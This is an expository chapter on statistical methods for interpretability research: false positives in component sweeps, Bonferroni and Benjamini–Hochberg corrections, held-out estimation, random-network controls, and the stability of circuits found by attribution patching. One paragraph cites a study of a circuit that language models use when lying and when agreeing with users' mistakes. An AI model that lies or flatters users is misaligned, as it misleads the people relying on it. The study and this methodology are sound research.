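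*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* gives some indirect evidence on when to use a median. When the paper corrected the scores of many neurons on one prompt, the median error gave better results than the mean error in all nine settings. A few neurons had very large errors, which would have distorted a mean-based correction for all the others. For averages over a dataset, the paper used the mean error, because a few very large errors also shift the average being corrected.

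## Testing which components have a real effect

If a researcher picks one head in advance and its 95% interval excludes zero, that is reasonable evidence that the head has an effect. But in a sweep, the researcher computes an interval for every head and then looks at the ones that stand out, and some of those intervals will exclude zero by chance.

### False positives in a sweep

A statistical test checks whether the data are compatible with a null hypothesis, which for a single head is usually that its population score is zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. A test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so it gives a false positive for about 5% of the components that have no average effect.

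If no component had an effect, testing each one at the 5% level would still flag about 7 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small and about 1,625 of its 32,491 edges. The scores of different heads often rise and fall together across prompt pairs, so false positives tend to come in groups. One dataset might produce no false positives among the heads and another 20, but the average is still about 7.

A component can have a small p-value even when its effect is negligible. Suppose a head has a mean score of only 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.27. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.0027, so the mean is 3.7 standard errors from zero. To find components that matter, a researcher can test whether the mean score exceeds some minimum, such as 0.1. With gradient approximations, a significant result shows only that the mean estimate differs from zero, and bias alone can cause that difference.

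### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. The chance of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the individual chances, so with $m$ tests at level $0.05/m$ it is at most 5%. This holds whether or not the tests are independent.

| Tests | Threshold for the p-value | Standard errors from zero | Pairs needed, relative to one test |
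|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 1 |
| 144 heads | 0.00035 | 3.58 | 3.3 |
| 32,491 edges | 0.0000015 | 4.81 | 6.0 |

The last column shows how many more pairs the same average score needs to reach the threshold. Correcting for all 32,491 edges takes only six times as many pairs as testing one edge. But the calculation uses the normal approximation far out in the tails, where it is least accurate for small samples.

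The Bonferroni correction is strict because it limits the chance of even one false positive. A researcher who selects 100 edges might accept a few false positives. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected components. To limit this rate to 5%, the researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and selects the first $k$ components.

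For example, suppose that ten components have these six smallest p-values and that the other four are above 0.1:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 |

The fifth-ranked p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure selects the first five components, including the fourth, even though its p-value exceeds its own limit. Bonferroni, with a threshold of 0.005, selects two components, and uncorrected tests select six.

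The usual guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg requires tests that are independent or positively related. Patching scores can be negatively correlated, for example when two heads matter on different templates. A stricter version works for any correlation by dividing every p-value limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 144 heads, this divisor is about 5.6.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) studies a circuit that models use both when lying and when agreeing with a user's mistakes. It applies the procedure to 18 tests, with three interventions on each of six models. Fourteen remain significant, including all six that use activation patching. This kind of correction covers only the tests that the researcher counts. If the researcher first searched hundreds of heads to find the circuit, correcting for 18 tests does not account for that search.

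### Why the highest scores are too high

Suppose ten heads each have a population score of 0.50, and each estimate has an independent, normal error with a standard error of 0.10. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.65. If the researcher measures the top-ranked head again on new pairs, its score will average 0.50, because the head ranked first due to a large positive error and the new estimate has a separate error.

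The overestimate is small when population scores differ by much more than the standard errors, because sampling error then rarely changes the ranking. It is largest when many components have similar scores, as edges often do.

Corrections for multiple tests don't solve this problem, and they can make it worse. Suppose a head has a population score of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.10. With the Bonferroni threshold for 144 heads, its estimate must reach 0.358 to count as significant. That happens about 6% of the time. In those cases, it is correct to conclude that the head has an effect, but the reported estimate averages about 0.40, twice the true score.

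Neuroscientists have had the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a 2009 paper by Vul and colleagues on brain-imaging studies whose non-independent analyses produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

### Selecting on one half, estimating on the other

The standard remedy is to use different pairs for selection and estimation:

1. Split the pairs at random into two halves before computing any scores.
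2. Rank all components on the first half and select, say, the top five.
3. Estimate the scores of those five on the second half, and report only these estimates.
4. Compare the estimates with those of control components that did not win the ranking.

The errors in the second half of the pairs are independent of the selection, so the estimates from that half are not biased upwards. The second half also needs fewer tests. For five heads, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, or 2.58 standard errors. Each standard error is 1.41 times as large with half the pairs, so an estimated effect must be 3.64 full-sample standard errors from zero, compared with 3.58 when testing all 144 heads on all the pairs. The split therefore barely raises the threshold, but it makes the selection less reliable because the selection uses only half the data.

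If a program generates the prompts, researchers can generate new pairs for the test instead of setting aside half of the existing ones. Patching only the five selected heads on 1,000 new pairs takes 7,000 forward passes, less than half of the 14,600 needed to patch every head on 100 pairs.

Controls are necessary because replacing or deleting almost any part of a network may do some damage. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) gives an example from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in cells. Zeroing up to 50 of the attention heads that ranked highest for gene regulation caused no significant loss of performance, but zeroing random heads did. If researchers had zeroed only heads that scored high on some other measure, and those heads were no different from random ones, they could have mistaken this general damage for a specific effect.

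### Huang's test of five heads

Huang followed this procedure in the earlier copying experiment on GPT-2 small. The experiment set heads to zero instead of patching them, but the statistics are the same. Each of the 200 prompts listed four random words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang split the prompts into two sets of 100, zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn, and measured how much the log-probability of the right word fell.

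The top five heads on the first half were heads 0, 7 and 10 in layer 0, head 3 in layer 1 and head 0 in layer 11. On the second half, their average effect was 0.412 nats (units of natural log-probability), with a 95% interval from 0.353 to 0.474. Huang compared this average with two kinds of control, each made up of 1,000 sets of five heads. Random sets averaged 0.029, and 90% of them fell between −0.033 and 0.113. Sets that had as many heads from each layer as the top five, but included none of those five, averaged 0.051, with a range of 0.001 to 0.098.

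The layer-matched control matters because four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where damage can affect every later layer. The result rules out the explanation that any heads from those layers would have done as well.

None of the 1,000 draws of either kind reached 0.412. If $k$ of $B$ draws match or exceed the observed value, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}$$

With $k = 0$ and $B = 1{,}000$, this gives 0.001, the smallest value that 1,000 draws allow. The true probability could be far lower. There are only 10,164 possible layer-matched sets, and the calculation just averages stored scores, so it would be easy to check them all.

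The interval shows how much the average might change with new prompts, while the p-value shows how unusual these five heads are among sets of heads measured on the same prompts. Both describe the five heads as a group. The average would also be 0.412 if one head had an effect of 2.06 and the other four had none, so claims about individual heads require a separate estimate for each.

The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed between the two halves (rank correlation 0.974). With 100 prompts in each half, sampling error was evidently small compared with the differences between heads, so selection probably inflated the top scores only slightly. Huang's results table omits the five heads' average on the first half, which would show how large the inflation was. The experiment also used only one random split.

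Both halves use the same sentence pattern and draw words from the same pool. The high correlation therefore supports the ranking for new words in this pattern, but not for other ways of testing whether a model can copy. To support a broader claim, a researcher would use several sentence patterns and assign all the examples of each pattern to the same half.

#### Is the effect specific to copying?

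Heads that matter for copying may also matter for other tasks. To test this, Huang zeroed the same five heads while the model added two numbers from 1 to 20, and subtracted the effect on arithmetic from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets of heads. About 8% of the random sets had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078).

Huang committed in advance to reporting the result of one more run, this time with 500 prompts per task. The heads again had much larger effects on copying than either control, but the difference between tasks fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The first result was therefore weak evidence of specificity, and a researcher who had stopped there might have overstated it. The new result does not prove that the heads are equally important for both tasks.

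The evidence for specificity was stronger in DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads. Its top five heads had an effect of 0.586 nats on new copying prompts and a difference between tasks of 0.492, which none of the 1,000 random sets matched.

#### An error that replication would not reveal

The code Huang started from mistakenly zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed the outputs of its heads, so it removed a bit of every head instead of one whole head. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two sets of scores had none of their top five heads in common.

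The wrong intervention measures the wrong quantity, and would do so again on the second half of the prompts. This mistake is separate from sampling error and can occur even with a stable ranking and a tiny p-value. Huang uses an automatic test to check, on a small model, that the intervention sets the chosen head's values to zero and leaves all the others unchanged.

### Components that the tests miss

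A component that fails a test may still have an effect. In the example with a population score of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.10, the head fails the Bonferroni-corrected test 94% of the time. The upper end of the head's interval is more informative than the failed test because it shows how large the effect could still be.

Some components that matter for the behaviour would have a low score even with unlimited data. When either of two components is enough for the behaviour, noising them one at a time misses both. Noising them together would reveal their effect.

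Attribution patching can also miss components by ranking them too low to be chosen for exact patching. Kramár and colleagues developed a check that uses the random sets of components from subset sampling to put an upper limit on the effects of all the components left out.

The check reverses the usual null hypothesis. For each component outside the top 1,024, the null hypothesis is that the absolute value of its population score is at least some threshold $\theta$. Rejecting it means that the component's effect is probably smaller than $\theta$. The test statistic, from Welch's test for two groups with unequal variances, is

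$$t_e = \frac{\theta - |\hat{\mu}_e|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/c_+ + s_-^2/c_-}}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_e$ is the estimated score of component $e$. The effects of the $c_+$ sets that contain $e$ have standard deviation $s_+$, and the effects of the $c_-$ sets without it have standard deviation $s_-$. A large $t_e$ gives a small p-value.

Suppose three components remain, with estimated effects of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, each with a standard error of 0.03. For $\theta = 0.15$, the statistics are 4.33, 3.33 and 2.33, and with many sets the p-values are about 0.00001, 0.0004 and 0.01. The largest, 0.01, is the p-value for the claim that at least one of the three has an effect of 0.15 or more, so the researcher can say with 99% confidence that all three effects are below 0.15.

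Kramár and colleagues look for the lowest threshold that still gives the desired confidence. They write "largest" in their appendix, but this must be a slip, because raising the threshold always lowers the p-value.

#### Why the largest p-value is enough

The researcher doesn't need a Bonferroni correction, even with thousands of components, because they conclude that nothing large was missed only after rejecting the null hypothesis for every component. If one component does have an effect of at least $\theta$, the researcher can reach this conclusion only by wrongly rejecting that component's null hypothesis, which has a probability of at most 1% in the example. Having to reject all the others as well can only make the mistake less likely.

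In an ordinary search for effects, testing more components raises the chance of a false positive, because a single small p-value is enough to claim a discovery. The AtP* check instead requires the data to satisfy a condition for every component, so adding components makes the check stricter.

The drawback is that the limit is loose. Even if none of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons had an effect, the largest estimate would be about 4.3 standard errors from zero by chance. The 99% limit adds another 2.3, which puts it 6.6 standard errors from zero. Running four times as many sets would halve the standard error, and therefore the limit.

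In one published example, the limit fell fairly early to the size of the largest effect that attribution patching had missed. In another, attribution patching had missed no large effects, and the limit kept falling as the number of sets grew. For a dataset of many pairs, the check took far fewer runs than patching the 1,024 selected components on every pair.

The confidence level depends on two assumptions. First, the effects of the sets must be roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found this mostly true on inspection, but suggest that a bootstrap may be more reliable. Second, the effects of components must approximately add up, because interactions bias the estimates. The limit applies to the average over the dataset, so a component could still have a large effect on a few prompts. The researchers saw a few components that responded only to one particular name.

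### Random networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple tests, the standard analysis found brain regions that responded to the emotions in the pictures.

The paper reproduces this with BERT, a language model, after setting all its weights to random values. Many tests for a correlation between features of the model's activations and the sentiment of 300 film reviews were significant at the 5% level without correction. According to the paper, these weak correlations would probably not remain significant after a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

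Correcting for multiple tests does not remove every false finding. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment so much better than chance that the result would have survived any such correction. But at no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialized copies of the model. For parts of speech, probes on the trained model were significantly better only at the middle layers. Random layers preserve much of the information already present in the words, so a probe can read it from their activations.

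The choice of control determines which explanation a significant result rules out. Beating random guessing rules out only the possibility that the activations contain no information. Beating a model with fully randomized weights rules out the possibility that the architecture alone produces the result. In an experiment on the locations of places, the paper kept the trained word embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomized only the later layers. Beating that control means training the later layers adds something to what the embeddings already contain.

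All three experiments used probes, so they do not show how often patching gives false findings in random networks. The same test would work for patching, but the researcher would have to choose the measure carefully. A random network has no systematic preference for the right name, so a patch has little to reduce. A trained model would easily have larger average scores, even if the method chose its heads badly. A more demanding measure would be how much higher the selected heads score on new pairs than other heads in the same network.

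Testing against random networks also takes many runs, because each network needs the full analysis. The p-value follows the same formula as in Huang's experiment, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. With a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads, the test would need at least 2,879 random networks.

### Tests of whole circuits

A researcher can also test a circuit as a whole. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied five tests to six published circuits. Two came from programs compiled into transformers, so the correct circuit was known. Two others came from GPT-2 small and handle indirect objects and greater-than comparisons. The last two came from much smaller models and handle repeating text (induction) and completing code documentation (docstrings). In the table, a more faithful circuit reproduces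 the full model's scores more closely.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit beats the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs | The circuit and the model do not perform equally well |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the model's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | The rest of the model still has information about the task |
| Minimality | Removing an edge matters more than removing a random added edge in over 90% of comparisons | The circuit contains an unnecessary edge |
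| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit in under 90% of draws | The circuit's faithfulness is not typical of random circuits |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one in at most 90% of draws | The damage is not typical of removing random circuits |

A circuit passes each of the first three tests if the researcher fails to reject the null hypothesis, so these tests are easier to pass with less data. Both compiled circuits passed all three, but none of the other four circuits passed the equivalence test. The circuit for indirect objects came closest, beating the full model on 24% of inputs, while the other three did so on 3% to 10%.

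Of those four circuits, only the induction circuit passed the independence test (p = 0.669), but its dataset contained just 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests would miss a real dependence, so this pass is weak evidence of independence. They report a p-value of 0.000 for greater-than because their formula leaves out the 1 that Huang adds to the numerator and denominator, but a finite number of random draws cannot justify a p-value of zero.

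Shi and colleagues apply the minimality test to every edge, so they use the Bonferroni correction, which here protects against wrongly calling an edge unnecessary. The induction circuit passed, but the two GPT-2 circuits failed. About half the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, could be removed without much loss of faithfulness. The result for the docstring circuit is unclear because it passed according to the main text, but fewer than half of its edges were significant according to the appendix.

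In the last two tests, a circuit has to beat random alternatives, and the result depends on how the researcher draws them. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random ones with 90%. The 90% result is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit missing a tenth of the edges will probably lack some that the task needs.

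In the partial necessity test, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include edges from the circuit being tested, the docstring circuit no longer passed. These comparisons show that the published circuits are better than random selections, but not that they are complete or that every edge belongs.

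The damage from removing a circuit can also be misleading. For both GPT-2 tasks, patching every edge in the model with activations from the corrupted prompt did less damage than patching only the circuit. This did not happen when Shi and colleagues used zeros instead, so they attribute it to the corrupted prompts. They conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

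## How score errors change the selected circuit

When a researcher selects a circuit by keeping the edges that score above a cut-off, a small error in the score of an edge near the cut-off can change whether the paper reports that edge in the circuit.

### Swaps near the cut-off

Suppose a circuit has room for only one of two edges. Their population scores differ by 0.02, and the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.03. The sample ranks them wrongly if the error exceeds 0.02, or 0.67 standard errors, in the wrong direction. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens about 25% of the time. Using four times as many pairs would lower the chance to about 9%. If the population scores differed by 0.10 instead, a sample of the original size would rank the edges correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

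Score errors mostly affect which edges near the cut-off are selected. Suppose a circuit has 20 edges, of which 14 score far above the cut-off and the other six are selected from 12 edges with nearly equal scores. Circuits from two samples will typically agree on three of those six. The two circuits then share 17 of the 23 edges that appear in either one, a Jaccard index of 0.74, even though the 14 strongest edges are clearly above the cut-off in both samples.

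The Jaccard index also depends on circuit size. If two circuits of $k$ edges share all but one edge, the index is $(k-1)/(k+1)$, which is 0.98 for 100 edges, 0.90 for 20 and 0.67 for five.

Many selection methods also require every edge to lie on a path from the input to the output, which can turn one swap into several. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) describes a common greedy algorithm that starts at the output and works backwards, adding only edges that feed into components already in the circuit. If an edge near the output narrowly misses the cut-off, the edges leading to it may have no other route to the output, in which case the algorithm leaves them out too, however high their scores.

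### Overlap between circuits from resampled data

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change with the data, using three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version). For each task and model, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets, found a circuit for each with EAP-IG, and measured the overlap between every pair of circuits with the Jaccard index. They repeated this with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. The table shows the mean overlaps.

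| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect objects | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect objects | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
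| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Mean of all settings listed | | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Mean of the first five | | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The second-to-last row gives the published averages, which do not all cover the same settings because the paraphrase experiment left out subject-verb agreement. On the five settings common to all three experiments, the average bootstrap overlap falls to 0.43, so the gap is wider than in the published averages. The perfect overlap for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement means little, because that circuit has only one edge. The detailed results omit GPT-2 small on greater-than.

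For an average over $n$ independent pairs, the variance between bootstrap samples is almost the same as the variance between new datasets of size $n$. Two bootstrap circuits should therefore overlap about as much as circuits from two new datasets, or slightly more if the new datasets also differ in wording. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than the individual edges are to sampling noise, but new and paraphrased datasets contain sampling noise too.

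Larger datasets in the other two experiments could explain the gap. If the number of swapped edges is proportional to the standard error, raising the overlap from 0.43 to 0.75 would take about eight times as many pairs. The paper does not state the dataset sizes, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

Circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's, also suggests that the experiments started from different data. For indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, it averaged 0.66 for the bootstrap circuits but 0.15 for new datasets and 0.16 for paraphrases. A circuit from a run without resampling had an error of 0.65, so resampling did not cause the high error. The comparison between 0.56 and 0.79 is therefore weak evidence about whether sampling noise matters more than wording. The low bootstrap overlaps still show that many of these circuits depend heavily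 on the sample.

Méloux and colleagues also conclude that larger models have less stable circuits. The clearest comparison is on the indirect object task, where the overlap was 0.67 in GPT-2 small and 0.34 to 0.39 in the Llama models. But in the run without resampling, the GPT-2 circuit has 20 edges and the Llama circuits have seven each. If the bootstrap circuits are similar in size, these overlaps correspond to about four swapped edges in GPT-2 and three or four in Llama. Circuit size could therefore explain most of the difference.

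### Overlap between analysis settings

Even on the same data, the selected circuit can change with the scoring method, the type of average and the replacement activations. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of these on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each resulting circuit with a median circuit. For every task, the median circuit was identical to at least one of the seven. Each table cell gives the circuit's number of edges and its Jaccard index with the median circuit.

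| Scoring method | Average | Replacement | Greater-than | Indirect objects | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 23; 0.417 | 3; 0.286 | 18; 0.536 |
| EAP-IG, activations | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 17; 0.098 | 12; 0.125 | 24; 0.531 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Median | Corrupted prompt | 10; 0.086 | 6; 1.000 | 21; 0.840 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean | 28; 1.000 | 7; 0.182 | 24; 0.960 |
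| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean by position | 33; 0.298 | 6; 1.000 | 22; 0.808 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16; 0.571 | 7; 0.182 | 25; 1.000 |
| Average of two gradients | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16; 0.419 | 9; 0.071 | 16; 0.577 |

The lowest overlap, 0.071, means that circuits of nine and six edges share one of their 14 distinct edges. Differences in circuit size also lower the index. The ten-edge circuit for greater-than could not have scored above 0.36 against a median circuit with 28 edges, even if all ten edges had matched.

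Some of this disagreement is not error, because changing the replacement or the type of average changes the population quantity, just as changing the noise amplitude does. The rows that differ only in scoring method are better evidence of error, because those methods are meant to approximate the same effects.

Within each task in this experiment, the five circuits that use corrupted-prompt replacements have almost the same error: 0.20 on greater-than, 0.69 on indirect objects, and 0.75 or 0.76 on subject-verb agreement. In the version without instruction tuning, indirect-object circuits with seven and 117 edges both have an error of 0.64. This pattern would arise if such small circuits hardly affected the output and the corrupted activations on all the other edges determined the answer. Testing a circuit with no edges would check this. Without that test, similar errors do not show that these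 circuits are equally good explanations.

A larger experiment on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small varied the type of resampling, average, replacement, scoring method and pruning together. Across 330 circuits, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared at least once. Of these, 231 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits and 94 in at least 30%. According to the frequency plot's caption, seven appeared in over 80%. But the accompanying list of the most frequent edges has only four above 80% and seven above 70%, so the caption may be wrong.

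The instability looks less severe in these frequencies than in the pairwise overlaps. The circuits differ, but they draw on about 1.4% of the edges, and a few edges appear in most of them. The most frequent edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits. Because the experiment varied both the data and the method, these figures do not estimate how often an edge would reappear in a new sample.

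### What a low overlap can mean

Sampling noise is the simplest explanation for low overlap between circuits found on different samples. If noise is the cause, using more pairs should increase the overlap, because the order of any two edges with different population scores eventually stops changing as the sample grows. A researcher can check this by finding circuits on samples of 250, 500 and 1,000 pairs. A steady rise in overlap with sample size suggests that noise caused the disagreement.

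If two interchangeable edges have exactly the same population score and only one place is left in the circuit, the choice between them is random at any sample size. Such ties can also produce several peaks in the distribution of circuit overlaps. Méloux and colleagues found several peaks for GPT-2 small and say that either a few borderline edges or several distinct circuits could explain them.

Low overlap can also result from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data would not determine a single circuit. For example, a model might carry a name to the output along two routes, either of which is enough for the right answer. A circuit with either route could reproduce the behaviour, so an accuracy test cannot distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues describe instability as consistent with non-identifiability but not proof of it. High overlap does not prove that a circuit is unique either,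 because a selection rule might return the same route every time.

A claim that several circuits are valid needs evidence that each one reproduces the model's behaviour on new prompts and that the circuits still differ when the dataset is large. Researchers can then swap the edges that differ between circuits to test whether those edges have the same function. This test is more informative than the Jaccard index, which treats losing the strongest edge the same as losing the weakest.

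Weighting edges by their scores better measures how much of the total effect two circuits share. In the 20-edge example, suppose the 14 strong edges score 1.0 each and the borderline edges 0.1 each. The shared edges then have a total score of 14.3, and the union of the two circuits has a total of 14.9. The weighted overlap is therefore 0.96, compared with 0.74 for the unweighted index. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core in their circuits.

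### Unfaithfulness on single prompts

A circuit that works well on average can score very badly on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues tried to explain this observation, which they credit to *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* by Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders (2024).

Let $Q_{\text{model}}$ be the change in the model's metric when the input goes from corrupted to clean, and let $Q_{\text{circuit}}$ be the same change when only the circuit's edges respond. Unfaithfulness is

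$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

A perfect circuit has an unfaithfulness of 0. As with other normalized effects, the value can be huge when the denominator, here the metric's change in the model, is tiny. If the metric changes by 0.01 in the model and 0.05 in the circuit, the unfaithfulness is 4, although the two changes differ by only 0.04.

Wu and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They selected a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over prompts could not have caused the poor scores. On one subject-verb template, with circuits of about 826 edges, most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. Prompts with a smaller $Q_{\text{model}}$ tended to have higher unfaithfulness but a smaller absolute gap between circuit and model.

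Small denominators are only part of the explanation. On prompts with a small $Q_{\text{model}}$, the scores were also spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size covered a smaller share of the total, although the effect it missed was small in absolute terms. For example, the selected edges might have a total score of 0.8 out of 1.0 on one prompt, but 0.1 out of 0.2 on another. Wu and colleagues call this selective contribution scaling, meaning that when the behaviour gets stronger, the contributions of the most important edges grow more than those of the rest.

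They consider the variation mostly harmless. Their results support reporting the absolute gap and, for a whole dataset, a ratio of averages instead of an average of ratios.

Unfaithfulness on one prompt can also rise as the circuit grows. On the prompt with the extreme score, it was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 when the researchers added more. Someone who stopped at the first low value would have chosen the smaller circuit partly by luck. To guard against this, Wu and colleagues also report the worst unfaithfulness at the chosen size or any larger one.

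### Filtering edges with the bootstrap

Using more pairs reduces the score errors, and a better scoring method, such as CEAP in the earlier resampling test, may also reduce them. Several newer methods instead change how a researcher selects edges from imprecise scores.

Nikankin and colleagues use the bootstrap to drop edges whose effects have an uncertain sign. They computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples and found that 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on indirect objects had both positive and negative averages. For Qwen-2.5 on a multiple-choice task, the share was 6.5%. Their filter works as follows:

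1. Draw ten datasets of the original size with replacement.
2. Compute each edge's average score on each dataset.
3. Take the mean $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of those ten averages.
4. Form the interval $\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\sigma_e/\sqrt{10}$.
5. Keep the edge if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on the positive or the negative side, and use $\mu_e$ as its score.

The interval in the fourth step is too narrow to account for sampling error. The standard deviation of the bootstrap averages, $\sigma_e$, is already an estimate of the standard error. Dividing it by √10 gives the uncertainty from using only ten resamples, which shrinks towards zero as resamples are added, even if the dataset stays the same. For an edge with a mean of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.03, the 95% interval should be about −0.04 to 0.08. The fourth step's formula gives 0.001 to 0.039, so the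 edge would pass a threshold of zero. The filter also does not correct for testing thousands of edges, so it does not guarantee any limit on false positives.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the filter on *MIB*, which measures faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve and rewards circuits that strongly favour the right answer. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, so it penalizes faithfulness above 1 as well as below it. Circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1 and a CMD of 0. The table compares greedy selection with and without the filter on the validation data.

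| Task and model | CPR, greedy | CPR, filtered | CMD, greedy | CMD, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Indirect objects, Gemma-2 | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
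| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

The filter raised CPR in all six settings but made CMD worse in four. It therefore helped find edges that promote the right answer, but the resulting circuit was often a less accurate copy of the model. CMD is the more relevant measure for explaining a model.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports strong CMD results on private test data for the submission by Nikankin and colleagues. It suggests that removing inconsistent edges may have made the circuits behave more like the full model. The validation results make this unlikely, and Nikankin and colleagues chose a combination without the bootstrap for CMD. This combination reserves a share of the circuit for edges with positive scores and uses integer programming to choose the best connected set. Neither paper measures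 whether filtered circuits overlap more from sample to sample, so the effect of filtering on stability is unknown.

### Random deletion with abstention

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee. Their method can use any algorithm that turns a dataset into a circuit:

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability $p$.
2. Run the algorithm on the remaining examples and record which components it selects.
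3. Repeat this many times, 1,000 in their experiments.
4. Certify a component as part of the circuit if its selection probability is above a threshold $\tau$, and as outside the circuit if its exclusion probability is.
5. Abstain on all other components and leave them out of the circuit.

A separate first batch of subsamples suggests whether to test each component for inclusion or exclusion. The tests use a binomial bound with a Bonferroni correction, so random variation in the 1,000 subsamples rarely causes a wrong certification.

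The guarantee covers a limited number of edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. An edit can affect a subsample only if the edited example is in it. With $r$ edits, a subsample contains none of the edited examples with probability $p^r$, so the edits can change a component's selection probability by at most $1 - p^r$. A component that starts above $\tau$ therefore stays above one half if

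$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, the right-hand side is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit.

That one edit could still lower a selection probability from 0.95 to 0.55. Most subsamples would still select the component, but a rerun would abstain on it because 0.55 is below the threshold. Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays unchanged, but they prove this only for the majority decision.

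The stability guarantee also does not cover an entirely new sample. The image-model experiments used 50 images per class and usually guaranteed stability against one edit, whereas a new dataset could replace all 50 images. The GPT-2 small experiments used 100 prompts and reached guarantees of up to 59 edits by deleting each prompt with probability 0.99. At that rate, subsamples contain one prompt on average, and about 37% are empty. An edge selected from every non-empty subsample would appear in only about 63% of the circuits, which is too low for certification, unless the algorithm also returned it for an empty dataset. Results at this deletion rate therefore depend on how the code handles empty subsamples.

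Deleting so many edges also means that the method keeps those the algorithm selects on nearly every small set of prompts, rather than those with the largest average score over the dataset. It could easily delete an edge that is essential for one template but irrelevant to the others.

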